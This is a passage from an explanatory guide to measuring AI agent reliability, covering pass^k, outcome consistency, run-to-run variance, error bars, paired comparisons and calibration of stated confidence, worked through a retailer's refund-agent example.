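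| Domain | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and finance | 31.8 | 36.4 | 33.2 | 20.6 |
| Healthcare administration | 29.7 | 30.9 | 27.2 | 26.8 |
| Software projects | 52.9 | 45.8 | 41.9 | 35.5 |
| Team collaboration | 47.7 | 54.6 | 65.2 | 50.4 |
| Food supply chain | 46.3 | 51.7 | 42.0 | 53.4 |
| Media creation | 46.3 | 45.2 | 52.8 | 41.7 |
| Overall | 43.9 | 43.8 | 43.2 | 37.0 |

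Each of the four models has the highest score in at least one task class, including GPT-5.4, which trails by about six points overall. Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor are less than a point apart overall, but Opus 4.6 scores 17.5 points higher on team collaboration and 11 points lower on software projects.

The smaller gaps may be noise, because each domain has only about 18 tasks and results vary a good deal from run to run. Shi and colleagues found that taking the best of three attempts raised scores by roughly eight points. Partial credit also makes every agent here look better than it is, since none fully completed more than 3.8% of the tasks. The table is stronger evidence that buyers should test agents on their own kind of work than that any one agent is best at media or healthcare.

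An interaction between agent and task class can matter to the retailer even when the overall rates are almost equal. Suppose a second agent succeeds on 96% of order queries, 92% of plain refunds and 76% of disputes. On the usual mix of contacts, its overall rate is 94.0%, against 94.1% for the current agent. If a failed order query costs the retailer 2 euros, a failed plain refund 40 and a failed dispute 120, the current agent's mistakes cost 3,428 euros per 1,000 contacts. The second agent makes one more mistake per 1,000 contacts, but its mistakes cost 2,296 euros in total, a third less.

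## Consistency across repeated runs

An agent that succeeds on 80% of simple refund claims may fail on the same fifth every time, or it may have a one-in-five chance of failing on each claim. Running each claim once gives a success rate of about 80% in both cases, so the retailer has to run the same claims several times to find out which is true. Each run should start from a fresh copy of the order database, so that a refund paid in one run doesn't affect the next.

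### pass@k and pass^k

pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs at the same task succeeds. pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. pass@k comes from code generation, where a program's tests can pick the working version out of several attempts. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where the agent has to get it right for every customer.

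To estimate them, a tester runs a task n times and counts c successes. Then

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The tester averages each figure over all the tasks. Suppose the cracked-kettle claim succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs, and 56 of those groups contain only successes, so pass^3 is 56/120, or 0.47. Only two runs failed, so every group of three contains a success, and pass@3 is 1.

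Cubing the measured success rate instead gives 0.51, but this method overestimates pass^k on average. For example, a task that succeeds half the time has a true pass^2 of 0.25. If it is run twice, squaring the measured rate gives 1 a quarter of the time, 0.25 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.375. The formula above gives 1 when both runs succeed and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25.

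Two hypothetical agents, X and Y, are each tested on ten tasks. X always solves eight of them and never solves the other two. Y solves each task with probability 0.8.

| Agent | Success rate | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Y | 0.80 | 0.8⁵ = 0.33 | 1 − 0.2⁵ = 0.9997 |

X is better for unattended work, as long as staff can recognise the tasks it can't do. If it fails only on gift-card refunds, the manager can send those to a person and leave the rest to X. She can't do the same with Y, because it could fail on any claim. With Y, a customer who makes three claims in a year would have an almost even chance of at least one going wrong.

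Y is better where someone can discard the failed attempts. If the retailer needs a script to export its order records and can test whether it works, five attempts by Y will almost certainly produce a good one. X would fail all five times if it can't do that task. But the test must be reliable, and Y's failed attempts must do no damage. If Y pays a refund to the wrong person, running it again doesn't recover the money.

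If the runs are independent, an agent with an average success rate of 80% can have a pass^5 (the probability that it succeeds on all five runs of a task, averaged over tasks) between 0.33 and 0.80. It is 0.33 if the agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, and 0.80 if it always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. A buyer therefore can't calculate pass^5 from a vendor's average success rate alone.

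### Outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues' outcome consistency score is (2p − 1)² averaged over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. It is closely related to how often two runs agree. If a task succeeds with probability p, two runs get the same verdict with probability p² + (1 − p)². Doubling that and subtracting 1 gives (2p − 1)². X scores 1 and Y scores 0.36.

Here are the three measures for four claims with five runs each:

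| Claim | Successes | pass^3 | pass@3 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked kettle | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shoes in the wrong size | 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Late return | 2 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Gift-card refund | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 55% of runs | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The gift-card refund raises the agent's average consistency even though the agent never gets it right. Consistent failure does not raise pass^k, so pass^k is the safer single figure for a manager who wants to know how often she can count on the agent to succeed.

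The February 2026 preprint used a different, incorrect formula for outcome consistency. It divided the sample variance of a task's results by p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs that passed, and subtracted the ratio from 1. For pass/fail results from K runs, the sample variance always equals p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1). With five runs, the ratio was therefore 1.25 for every task with mixed results, giving a score of −0.25, which the calculation then raised to 0. A task the agent passed four times scored the same as one it passed twice, and the average score was just the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. Princeton credits four readers with spotting the mistake.

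Princeton's explanation blames the factor K/(K − 1), but removing that factor alone would not have fixed the score. The ratio would have been exactly 1, and every mixed task would still have scored 0. The corrected formula works because it divides by 1/4, the largest variance that pass/fail results can have:

1 − p(1 − p) / (1/4) = (2p − 1)²

Even the corrected score is too high when there are few runs. Suppose an agent succeeds at random half the time, so its true score is 0. Five runs can turn out in 32 equally likely ways. In 2 of them all the runs agree (score 1), in 10 one run differs from the others (0.36), and in 20 the runs split three to two (0.04). The average is

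(2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04) / 32 = 0.2

The measured success rate varies by chance around the true one, and that variation pushes the score up. If s is the true score, the average measured score is s + (1 − s)/K. To correct for this, the tester can calculate

s = (K × measured score − 1) / (K − 1)

Y, for example, would score 0.49 on average over five runs, and the correction brings this back to 0.36. Princeton leaves the scores uncorrected because it wants to describe the runs it observed. This doesn't distort a ranking of agents that all had five runs. But uncorrected scores from tests with different numbers of runs aren't comparable, because a coin-flip agent would score 0.5 on average with two runs and 0.1 with ten.

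### Actions, order and cost

Two runs can reach the same result by different routes. Rabanser and colleagues measure this in two ways, comparing every pair of runs of the same task.

Consistency of actions compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs. It is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the types occur in the same proportions in both runs and 1 when the runs have no type in common.

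Consistency of order compares two sequences by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer one and subtracting the result from 1.

Suppose one run at the kettle claim looks up the order, checks the policy and pays the refund. The scores for a second run would be:

| Second run | Actions | Order |
|---|---|---|
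| Look up order, check policy, pay | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Look up order twice, check policy, pay | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Check policy, look up order, pay | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Look up order, pay, check policy | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The last two rows have the same scores, but only the last would worry the manager, because the agent paid before it knew whether the policy allowed the refund. If the agent stopped halfway, it would have paid the refund without any check. Rabanser and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that sometimes charges a customer's card before it checks the stock. Order also matters to an auditor who has to follow many runs and to a programmer who has to undo one.

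Consistency of resource use is measured with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The score is e raised to minus that value, averaged over resources such as money, time and model calls. It counts only successful runs, so that early failures don't distort it. If five successful runs cost 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60 cents, the mean and standard deviation are both 20 cents, and the score is e⁻¹, or 0.37. Consistent resource use matters when the retailer has to set a budget or promise a reply within a minute, but the score doesn't measure whether customers get the right refund.

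### What repeated runs found in 2024

The best agent Yao and colleagues tested on τ-bench, built on GPT-4o, succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on a task in all eight runs, was below 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%, and if it had always failed on the same tasks, pass^8 would have been 61%. The actual result was between these two figures, so the agent found some tasks harder than others, but its results also varied between runs of the same task.

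The agent ran at temperature 0, where temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The simulated customer ran at temperature 1, so it phrased the request differently from run to run. This is closer to a retailer's real traffic than exact repeats would be, but some of the inconsistency may have come from the customer, especially on tasks with vague instructions. GPT-4o is long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

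### Why computer-use agents succeed once and then fail

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) examines the causes of inconsistency between runs, using OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. An agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of the tasks, but in all ten on only about 36%. It therefore had a mix of successes and failures on about 42% of the tasks.

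They then changed one condition at a time and reran the same tasks three times each. They used two paired tests, which compare each task with itself and so remove the effect of differences in difficulty between tasks.

- McNemar's test counts the tasks that changed category, where a task counts as reliably solved if all three runs succeed. If b tasks became reliable and c stopped being reliable, the statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.
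- The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares the number of successes on each task before and after. It can detect a task going from one success to two, which McNemar's test ignores.

Suppose the retailer rewrites the agent's instructions, and 15 claims become reliable while 5 stop being so. The statistic is 100/20, or 5, which is significant. If 45 became reliable and 35 stopped being so, the net gain would still be 10, but the statistic would be only 1.25. With that many claims moving in both directions, that gain could easily be chance.

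For three of the models, pass^3 changed as follows.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, no specific feedback | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries with feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

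Clearer instructions made significantly more tasks reliable for GPT-5 and Claude. For Kimi, the number of successes per task rose significantly, but the number of reliable tasks did not. Cosmetic changes to the screen caused a significant loss only for Claude. The gains from clearer instructions and feedback probably overstate what a company could achieve, because the instructions drew on the benchmark's grading scripts and the feedback drew on the grader's results. Both therefore gave the agent information about what the grader checked, whereas a manager has to know what she wants and write it down.

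Removing randomness from the model helped less reliably. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made three smaller models always choose the most likely word, pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. For all three, pass^3 remained below the average success rate. Setting the temperature to zero therefore may not make a retailer's agent consistent.

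The gap between occasional and repeated success also appears outside desktop tasks. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) cites another benchmark, CAR-bench, where frontier agents succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks in the hardest category.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues made the broadest comparison. Its final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted GAIA's 165 validation tasks and the 26 sound τ-bench airline tasks five times each, with one harness per benchmark. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it and left reasoning models at their default settings. Companies often use a higher temperature to get better results, so their agents may be less consistent than these.

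Princeton's leaderboard averages the two benchmarks. The lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents were:

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Consistency of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Consistency of order | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Consistency of cost and effort | 0.68 | 0.81 |

After correction for the small number of runs, the outcome scores imply that two runs of the same task have different outcomes about 8% of the time for the best agent and 28% for the worst. Every agent was more consistent in which actions it took than in their order. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents need more stable planning as well as better choices of action.

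They also report that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, which makes their behavior vary more. Part of the effect may be that smaller models fail consistently. The least accurate of the 15 agents on the leaderboard succeeded on 16.7% of tasks, yet only the four most accurate agents exceeded its outcome consistency of 0.80. The agent with the lowest outcome consistency had a success rate of 50.3%, and tasks that succeed about half the time score worst on this measure. A buyer who chose a small model for its consistency could therefore get one that consistently mishandles refunds.

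Task difficulty has a similar effect. On GAIA, some models became more consistent as the tasks got harder, probably because they failed every time, while others became less consistent. Most models' costs became less predictable on harder tasks, and the Gemini and Claude models took many more actions on them.

An agent's consistency also depends on the kind of work. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency score, combining outcomes, actions and costs, of 0.61 on one of the two benchmarks and 0.84 on the other. This gap of 0.23 is wider than the full range of the 15 agents' averages, from 0.69 to 0.84. For a retailer, an agent's consistency on the retailer's own refund claims is therefore better evidence than its leaderboard rank.

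Repeating a task in the same words also misses variation in phrasing, since customers often word the same claim differently. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each task five times with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Averaged over the two benchmarks, agents' success rates on the rewritten tasks were 76% to 96% of their rates on the originals. The manager can easily repeat this test by collecting five real messages that ask for the same refund.

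### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues' main claim is that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy came with only small gains in reliability. They found moderate improvement on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Their reliability score is the average of three parts: consistency, the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence, and robustness to rewording, tool faults and format changes. Safety has a separate score. Comparing the least and most accurate agents on the leaderboard shows that the three parts behave very differently.

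| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Stated confidence | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Most of the difference in reliability comes from stated confidence. Robustness started close to its maximum of 1, so it could hardly rise. Averaging it with the other two measures makes reliability look like it improved more slowly than stated confidence alone.

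The consistency formula adds to the apparent lag. Suppose an agent has the same chance of success on every task, and successive versions raise that chance from 20% to 50% to 80%. Its outcome consistency goes from 0.36 to 0 and back to 0.36, so a chart of consistency would show no progress. Its pass^5 rises from 0.0003 to 0.03 to 0.33. A customer would notice the improvement, though the agent would still be too unreliable to handle refunds unattended.

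This makes it hard to say that one quantity "lags" the other. A ten-point gain in accuracy is not equivalent to a gain of 0.10 in the reliability score. Rabanser and colleagues concede that their choice of measures and way of combining them are subjective, and suggest that users weight the parts to suit their own work. That is sensible advice for a buyer, but it doesn't establish that the two scales can be compared. A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview points out that the average may count the same property twice if the measures are correlated, and asks for an analysis of those correlations and guidance on choosing the weights.

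The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that agents became much more accurate but even the best still sometimes succeed and sometimes fail at the same task. An accuracy score doesn't show how often this happens. The newest models in the study were released in May 2026, so it is unknown whether later models still have this problem.

The gap would close if agents became perfectly accurate, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current agents are far from perfect, and that one agent can fail on the same tasks every time while another with the same accuracy fails unpredictably. The arithmetic supports them at the accuracies they measured. An agent with an average success rate of m must have an outcome consistency of at least (2m − 1)². That minimum is 0.36 at 80%, so X and Y can both exist. It rises to 0.81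 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%, so the manager would learn little from the score of an agent that good and more from reading its few failures.

The four most accurate agents, with success rates of 75% to 80%, scored 0.81 to 0.87 for outcome consistency. That puts them much closer to X than to Y, so most of their failures recur on the same tasks. If the retailer's agent behaves the same way, the retailer can look for what those tasks have in common and avoid giving them to the agent.

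The case for consistent actions is weaker than the case for consistent outcomes. An agent may have several good ways to settle a claim, and one that can change its approach may cope better when a tool fails or a page looks different. Rabanser and colleagues agree that varied routes can be useful, and suggest leaving action consistency out of the overall score where it doesn't suit the job and treating it as a diagnostic instead.

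Evidence is mixed on whether agents do better when they follow the same plan on every run. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had three agents write a plan once and reuse it on every run, and also removed the randomness in the model's choice of words. Compared with the ordinary setting, the number of tasks completed reliably rose by 23 for OpenCUA and 14 for UI-TARS but fell by one for Qwen. Plans drawn from earlier runs, with the benchmark's scores used to identify which runs had succeeded, raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 57.6% to 65.1% over two rounds. For Claude, the first round lowered pass^3 from 67.3% to 63.2%, and the second brought it back to 66.2%. Lee and colleagues describe a study of six models on 19 tasks in which agents that used their tools in a consistent order were also more often correct. But easy tasks could produce both the consistent order and the correct answers, so the result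 doesn't show that fixing the order would help.

The retailer needs the policy check to come before the payment, and the harness can enforce that order by blocking any payment without a recorded check. The agent's steps can otherwise differ between runs.

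## Sources of variance and how to put error bars on a score

An agent is inconsistent if its results vary when it repeats the same task, whereas the variance of its score describes how much the score would change if someone repeated the whole measurement. Agent X, which always solves 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, is perfectly consistent, but it could easily score 76% or 84% on another 100 tasks of the same kind. Agent Y, which has an 80% chance of solving each task, is inconsistent, but its score over 10,000 tasks would rarely be more than a percentage point from 80%.

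A score can move for at least seven reasons:

| Source | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|
| The tasks drawn | This month's 100 test claims happen to include more gift cards |
| Chance within a run | The agent checks the courier's record on one run and skips it on the next |
| Wording of the request | "My kettle came cracked" or "kettle broken on arrival, refund pls" |
| Tool and data formats | The courier's system starts to write "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00" |
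| The harness | An engineer raises the limit on retries |
| The grader | A different language model judges the borderline replies |
| Changes over time | The provider updates the model |

An error bar covers only the factors that varied during the test. If every run used the same wording and the same grader, the error bar doesn't include how much the score would change with a different wording or grader.

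### The standard error of a score

Suppose a test has T tasks with K runs each, and each task has its own true success rate p. Two quantities determine the variance of the average score. The variance between tasks, B, is the variance of p from one task to another. The variance within tasks, W, is the average of p(1 − p), which is how much a single pass or fail varies around its task's own rate. Averaging K runs of a task divides W by K but leaves B alone, because repeating a hard task doesn't make it any less hard. Averaging over T independently drawn tasks then divides the total by T:

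variance of the score = (B + W/K) / T

The standard error is the square root of this variance, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score. With 100 tasks, X and Y have these standard errors:

| Agent | B | W | One run per task | Five runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.16 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Y | 0 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.018 |

Repeating the runs makes Y's score more precise but not X's, because X gives the same result every time it repeats a task. A tester who treated X's 500 runs as 500 independent results would report a standard error of 0.018, less than half the true figure. Statisticians call this a failure to account for clustering. Runs of the same task tend to have similar results, so they provide less information than runs of different tasks.

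The tester can avoid this mistake without knowing B and W by averaging the runs of each task, taking the standard deviation of the T averages and dividing it by √T. This works because the averages already contain both kinds of variance in the right proportions.

With a budget of 500 runs, running 500 different tasks once each gives a standard error of 0.018 for both agents. New tasks always reduce the standard error at least as much as repeats do. Repeats are still worthwhile when tasks take a lot of work to write, or when the manager also wants to measure consistency.

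Tasks may also come in clusters. *AgentLens* has 32 test cases, made up of 16 scenarios that each have one neutral and one rude simulated user. A scenario that is hard with one user is probably hard with the other, so it is safer to average the two scores and count 16 tasks.

### When the tasks are the whole population

B belongs in the formula if the tasks are a sample from a larger set, such as next month's claims. If the retailer instead keeps a fixed set of 100 standard claims and only wants to know whether the agent handles those, the choice of tasks adds no variance, so B drops out and the variance is W/(KT). X's standard error is then zero, while Y's is still 0.04 with one run per claim and 0.018 with five.

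The same test score can therefore have two correct error bars, a narrower one for benchmark accuracy and a wider one for generalised accuracy. A manager deciding what to delegate needs the wider one.

### How much scores move between identical runs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured run-to-run noise on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 trajectories in total. The best and worst of ten runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. A two-point gain between single runs of an old and a new agent could therefore easily be chance.

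Those standard deviations are for a fixed set of tasks, so they leave out B. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 34.4% in one harness with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which implies that W and B are both about 0.11. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error to about 0.5 points for those 500 tasks, but only to about 1.6 points for similar tasks in general.

Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the noise, and for one combination the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. The calculation that finds the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) isn't exactly repeatable. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with the hardware and with the other requests the server is processing. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the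 model picks, and the model then generates the rest of its output from different text.

Bjarnason and colleagues give an example from a repair to the web framework Django. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with 93 identical tokens and then differed slightly in phrasing. One run then searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed. A temperature of zero only delays such differences. For DeepSWE-preview in one harness, it moved the median position of the first difference from token 5 to token 56 and cut the success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. A tester who lowers the temperature to get steadier scores may therefore be measuring a worse agent than the one in use.

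Simpler tasks produce much less noise. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 150 tasks that each require turning one request into the correct tool calls. Over ten runs at temperature zero, the result changed on only one task for a small Llama model, three for a larger one and four for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A likely reason is that each task needs only one response, so small differences have little chance to grow. The retailer should therefore measure the noise on its own tasks, with separate measurements for order queries that need one lookup and disputes that need thirty steps.

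The noise can also be concentrated in certain tasks. Podivilov and colleagues ran an agent built on GLM-5.1 through *AgentLens* five times. The agent passed the formal checks every time on 15 of the 32 cases and failed every time on one. Its results varied on the other 16, which are half the benchmark, though the paper describes the unstable cases as a small set. The formal checks accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the overall quality score, and the language-model judges' ratings accounted for the rest.

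The number of passes on each case gives a W of about 0.13, so a single run's pass rate on these 32 cases has a standard error of about 6 points. In the same harness, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 81.2% of the cases and GPT-5.5 passed 75.0%, a difference of two cases. If those agents are anywhere near as variable, that difference could easily come from run-to-run variation. They may vary less, though, because Podivilov and colleagues chose a mid-range model to expose the benchmark's variance.

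### Wording and formats

Chen and colleagues also made four harmless edits to each request, such as removing extra spaces or adding a reminder to use the tools. The edits changed which tasks passed but barely changed average accuracy. Gemini stayed between 80% and 82%, and the larger Llama stayed at 82%.

They report that rewording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning, but this ratio compares unlike quantities. The figure for reruns is the standard deviation of a whole score, averaged over 150 tasks, while the figure for rewording is the standard deviation of results on single tasks, which is naturally much larger. A fairer comparison is the share of tasks whose result differs between two runs, which their data allow one to estimate:

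| Model | Same wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama, small | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama, larger | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Rewording therefore added variation for two of the models and little or none for the third.

In the Princeton tests, where GPT-4o rewrote the tasks in the style of a hurried user, the effect on average success was larger and varied widely between models. Rabanser and colleagues also told the simulated τ-bench customer to use the same style in later messages. The rewrites were supposed to preserve the meaning, but some changed the difficulty. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewrite of this question names both France and Paris, so the agent has two fewer steps to work out. Some of the change in success rates may therefore come from easier or harder tasks rather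 than from sensitivity to wording.

To vary tool and data formats, Rabanser and colleagues renamed fields (`flight_number` became `flightNumber`), rewrote times and dates, and wrapped each response in an extra layer. The software translated the agent's calls back, so the database stayed the same. Most agents kept nearly all of their original success rate. The researchers caution that these edits cover only some of the changes that agents meet in practice. The main results use the middle of three intensities, while the harshest also abbreviates names (`flight_number` becomes `flt_no`) and adds irrelevant text.

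Both tests divide the success rate after the change by the rate before it and cap the result at 1. If a change has no real effect, chance will raise the success rate about as often as it lowers it. The cap removes the increases but keeps the decreases, so the average score still falls slightly below 1. A score of 0.98 is therefore weak evidence that the change did harm.

The manager can include variation in wording in the error bar by collecting real messages for each claim and using a different one on each run. W then includes the effect of wording as well as chance, and so does the standard error.

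### Harness, host and grader

More runs don't average out the effect of a harness or a grader, because every run uses the same one. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in one harness and 34.9% in the other. Ten runs in each harness gave a precise score, but the score from one harness would have been a poor estimate of the score from the other.

The company that hosts a model can affect its score. On *AgentLens*, GLM-5.1 had an average quality score of 67.3 over five runs on the testers' own servers, but scored 60.6 through an outside service. The standard deviation between runs was only 0.9, so run-to-run noise probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The pass rate on formal checks, however, was higher through the outside service, at 80.6% compared with 72.5%.

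Podivilov and colleagues tested the effect of the grader by having GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same runs by agents built on those two models. The judges picked different winners in 23% of comparisons. In 18% of all comparisons, each judge preferred the agent from its own family, and in 5% each preferred the other agent. Both judges still rated the GPT-5.5 agent higher on average, so the choice of judge mattered mainly in close cases. A buyer comparing two similar agents could use judges from two companies and report both results.

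### Changes over time

A score can also go out of date when the retailer has changed nothing, because the provider may update the model or the courier may rename the fields in its records. Jarmak points out that repeating a test locally cannot remove drift caused by a provider's updates. She recommends fixing the model version or, if the provider doesn't allow that, recording that the version wasn't fixed. The software that Chen and colleagues used checked the model's identity on every response and would have stopped the experiment if it had changed, but this check works only if the provider reports the change.

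Suppose the retailer's agent succeeded on 88% of test claims in March, and on 91% in June after an engineer rewrote the prompt. The new prompt may have helped, but a model update in May could also explain the gain. To separate the two, the engineer should run both prompts in the same week, alternating between them, so that any drift affects both. Comparing the old prompt's June score with its March score then gives an estimate of the drift.

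### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

Suppose the engineer does this with 100 claims, running each claim five times per prompt, and again gets 88% and 91%. If the standard deviation of the claims' averages is 25 points for each prompt, each score has a standard error of 2.5 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives the difference a standard error of 3.5 points (√(2.5² + 2.5²)) and a 95% interval from about −4 to +10 points.

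But both prompts faced the same claims, so the engineer can subtract the results claim by claim. This removes the difficulty that the claims have in common. Suppose 85 claims had the same success rate with both prompts, 10 gained two successes out of five, and 5 lost one. The average difference is

(10 × 0.4 − 5 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.03

The standard deviation of the 100 differences is 0.131, so the standard error is 1.3 points and the 95% interval is about 0.4 to 5.6 points. The rise is probably real, though it could be very small.

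The engineer can get a similar interval without assuming a bell-shaped distribution by using a bootstrap, which resamples the data:

1. Draw 100 claims at random from the 100, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each claim drawn, keep all ten runs together, five from each prompt.
3. Calculate the difference between the two success rates.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

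Resampling individual runs instead of whole claims would ignore the clustering and usually make the interval too narrow. If several claims share a scenario, the engineer should resample whole scenarios. Resampling only a handful of units is also risky. Jarmak cites a reinforcement learning experiment where a bootstrap over fewer than ten runs gave false positives about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

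Pairing works only if both versions face the same task. Jarmak found that one of her planned experiments altered the code repository for one version but not the other, so she treated the pairing as invalid even though the task labels matched.

In another example from Jarmak, one setup beat another by 0.054 in a single run on five coding tasks, largely because of a 0.300 advantage on one task. After three runs of each, the lead was 0.0035, with an interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074, and the advantage on that task had disappeared. A significance test on single runs may not prevent someone from mistaking a chance lead for a real one, because it can show that two particular runs differed but not that one system is better. Jarmak cites a study of language software that compared single runs of two identical systems and found "significant" differences in up to 26% of comparisons.

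### How many runs a comparison needs

Before testing, the engineer should decide what gain would be worth having and check that the test could detect it. Bjarnason and colleagues give a formula for a fixed set of tasks. If σ is the standard deviation between complete runs of the test and Δ is the true difference, the number of runs for each agent is

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

The 1.96 sets the rate of false positives at 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which statisticians call the power of the test. With their median σ of 1.5 points, the formula gives:

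| True difference | Runs of the whole test per agent |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 1 point | 36 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. These figures are for a test of 500 tasks. With 100 tasks of the same kind, σ would be about 3.4 points, and detecting a 2-point difference would take 45 runs. Either test would take 4,500 task attempts per agent.

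The formula covers only run-to-run noise, so it can show which agent is better on those tasks but not on similar tasks in general. A new prompt may help with some claims and hurt with others, and only more claims can show how the gains and losses balance out. For that question, the number of claims needed is

T = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / Δ)²

where s is the standard deviation of the differences between paired claims. In the retailer's test s was 0.131, so detecting a true gain of 3 points takes about 150 claims with five runs per prompt. With only 100 claims, the test had about a 63% chance of detecting such a gain. More runs per claim would reduce s, but only until the remaining variation comes from the prompt's real effects on different claims. Jarmak cites a worked example where more answers per question reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%.

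A test that is too small also exaggerates the gains it detects. With a standard error of 1.3 points, a measured gain has to reach about 2.6 points to count as significant. If the new prompt's true gain is 1 point, every significant gain will be at least two and a half times the true gain.

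## How to check stated confidence against outcomes

A success rate describes a whole class of work, so even a precise one can't show the retailer's manager which of next week's refunds will go wrong. If the agent reports a probability of success with each refund, she may be able to use those probabilities to choose which refunds to check. First she has to find out how well the agent's past probabilities matched the results.

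### Collecting the reports

1. Define the event. The agent should forecast exactly what the grader will judge, such as "the right customer gets the right refund, without help from staff".
2. Record the report before anyone knows the outcome, and at the same point in every run. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents before, during and after their runs. These are different forecasts, because an agent that has just finished a refund has seen more evidence than one that has only read the request.
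3. Grade the run without looking at the report. An employee who has read "95% confident" may look less carefully for a mistake.
4. Keep every run, including those that the agent abandoned or that ran out of time.
5. Compare the reports with the grader's verdicts.

A check should specify which event the confidence refers to, because an agent's confidence in its next action can differ greatly from its confidence in the whole task. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, asked for both at every step in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Over the last ten of the 50 steps allowed, an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B rated its single actions 31 points too low and its chance of completing the task 42 points too high.

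The manager also can't work out how likely the whole task is to succeed by multiplying the agent's confidence in each step. Suppose a refund has two steps, finding the order and calculating the amount, and the agent gets each step right half the time and reports 50% for each. Multiplying gives 25%. But half the refunds will be right if the steps succeed or fail together, as they may when both depend on the same customer record, and none will be right if the steps never succeed in the same run.

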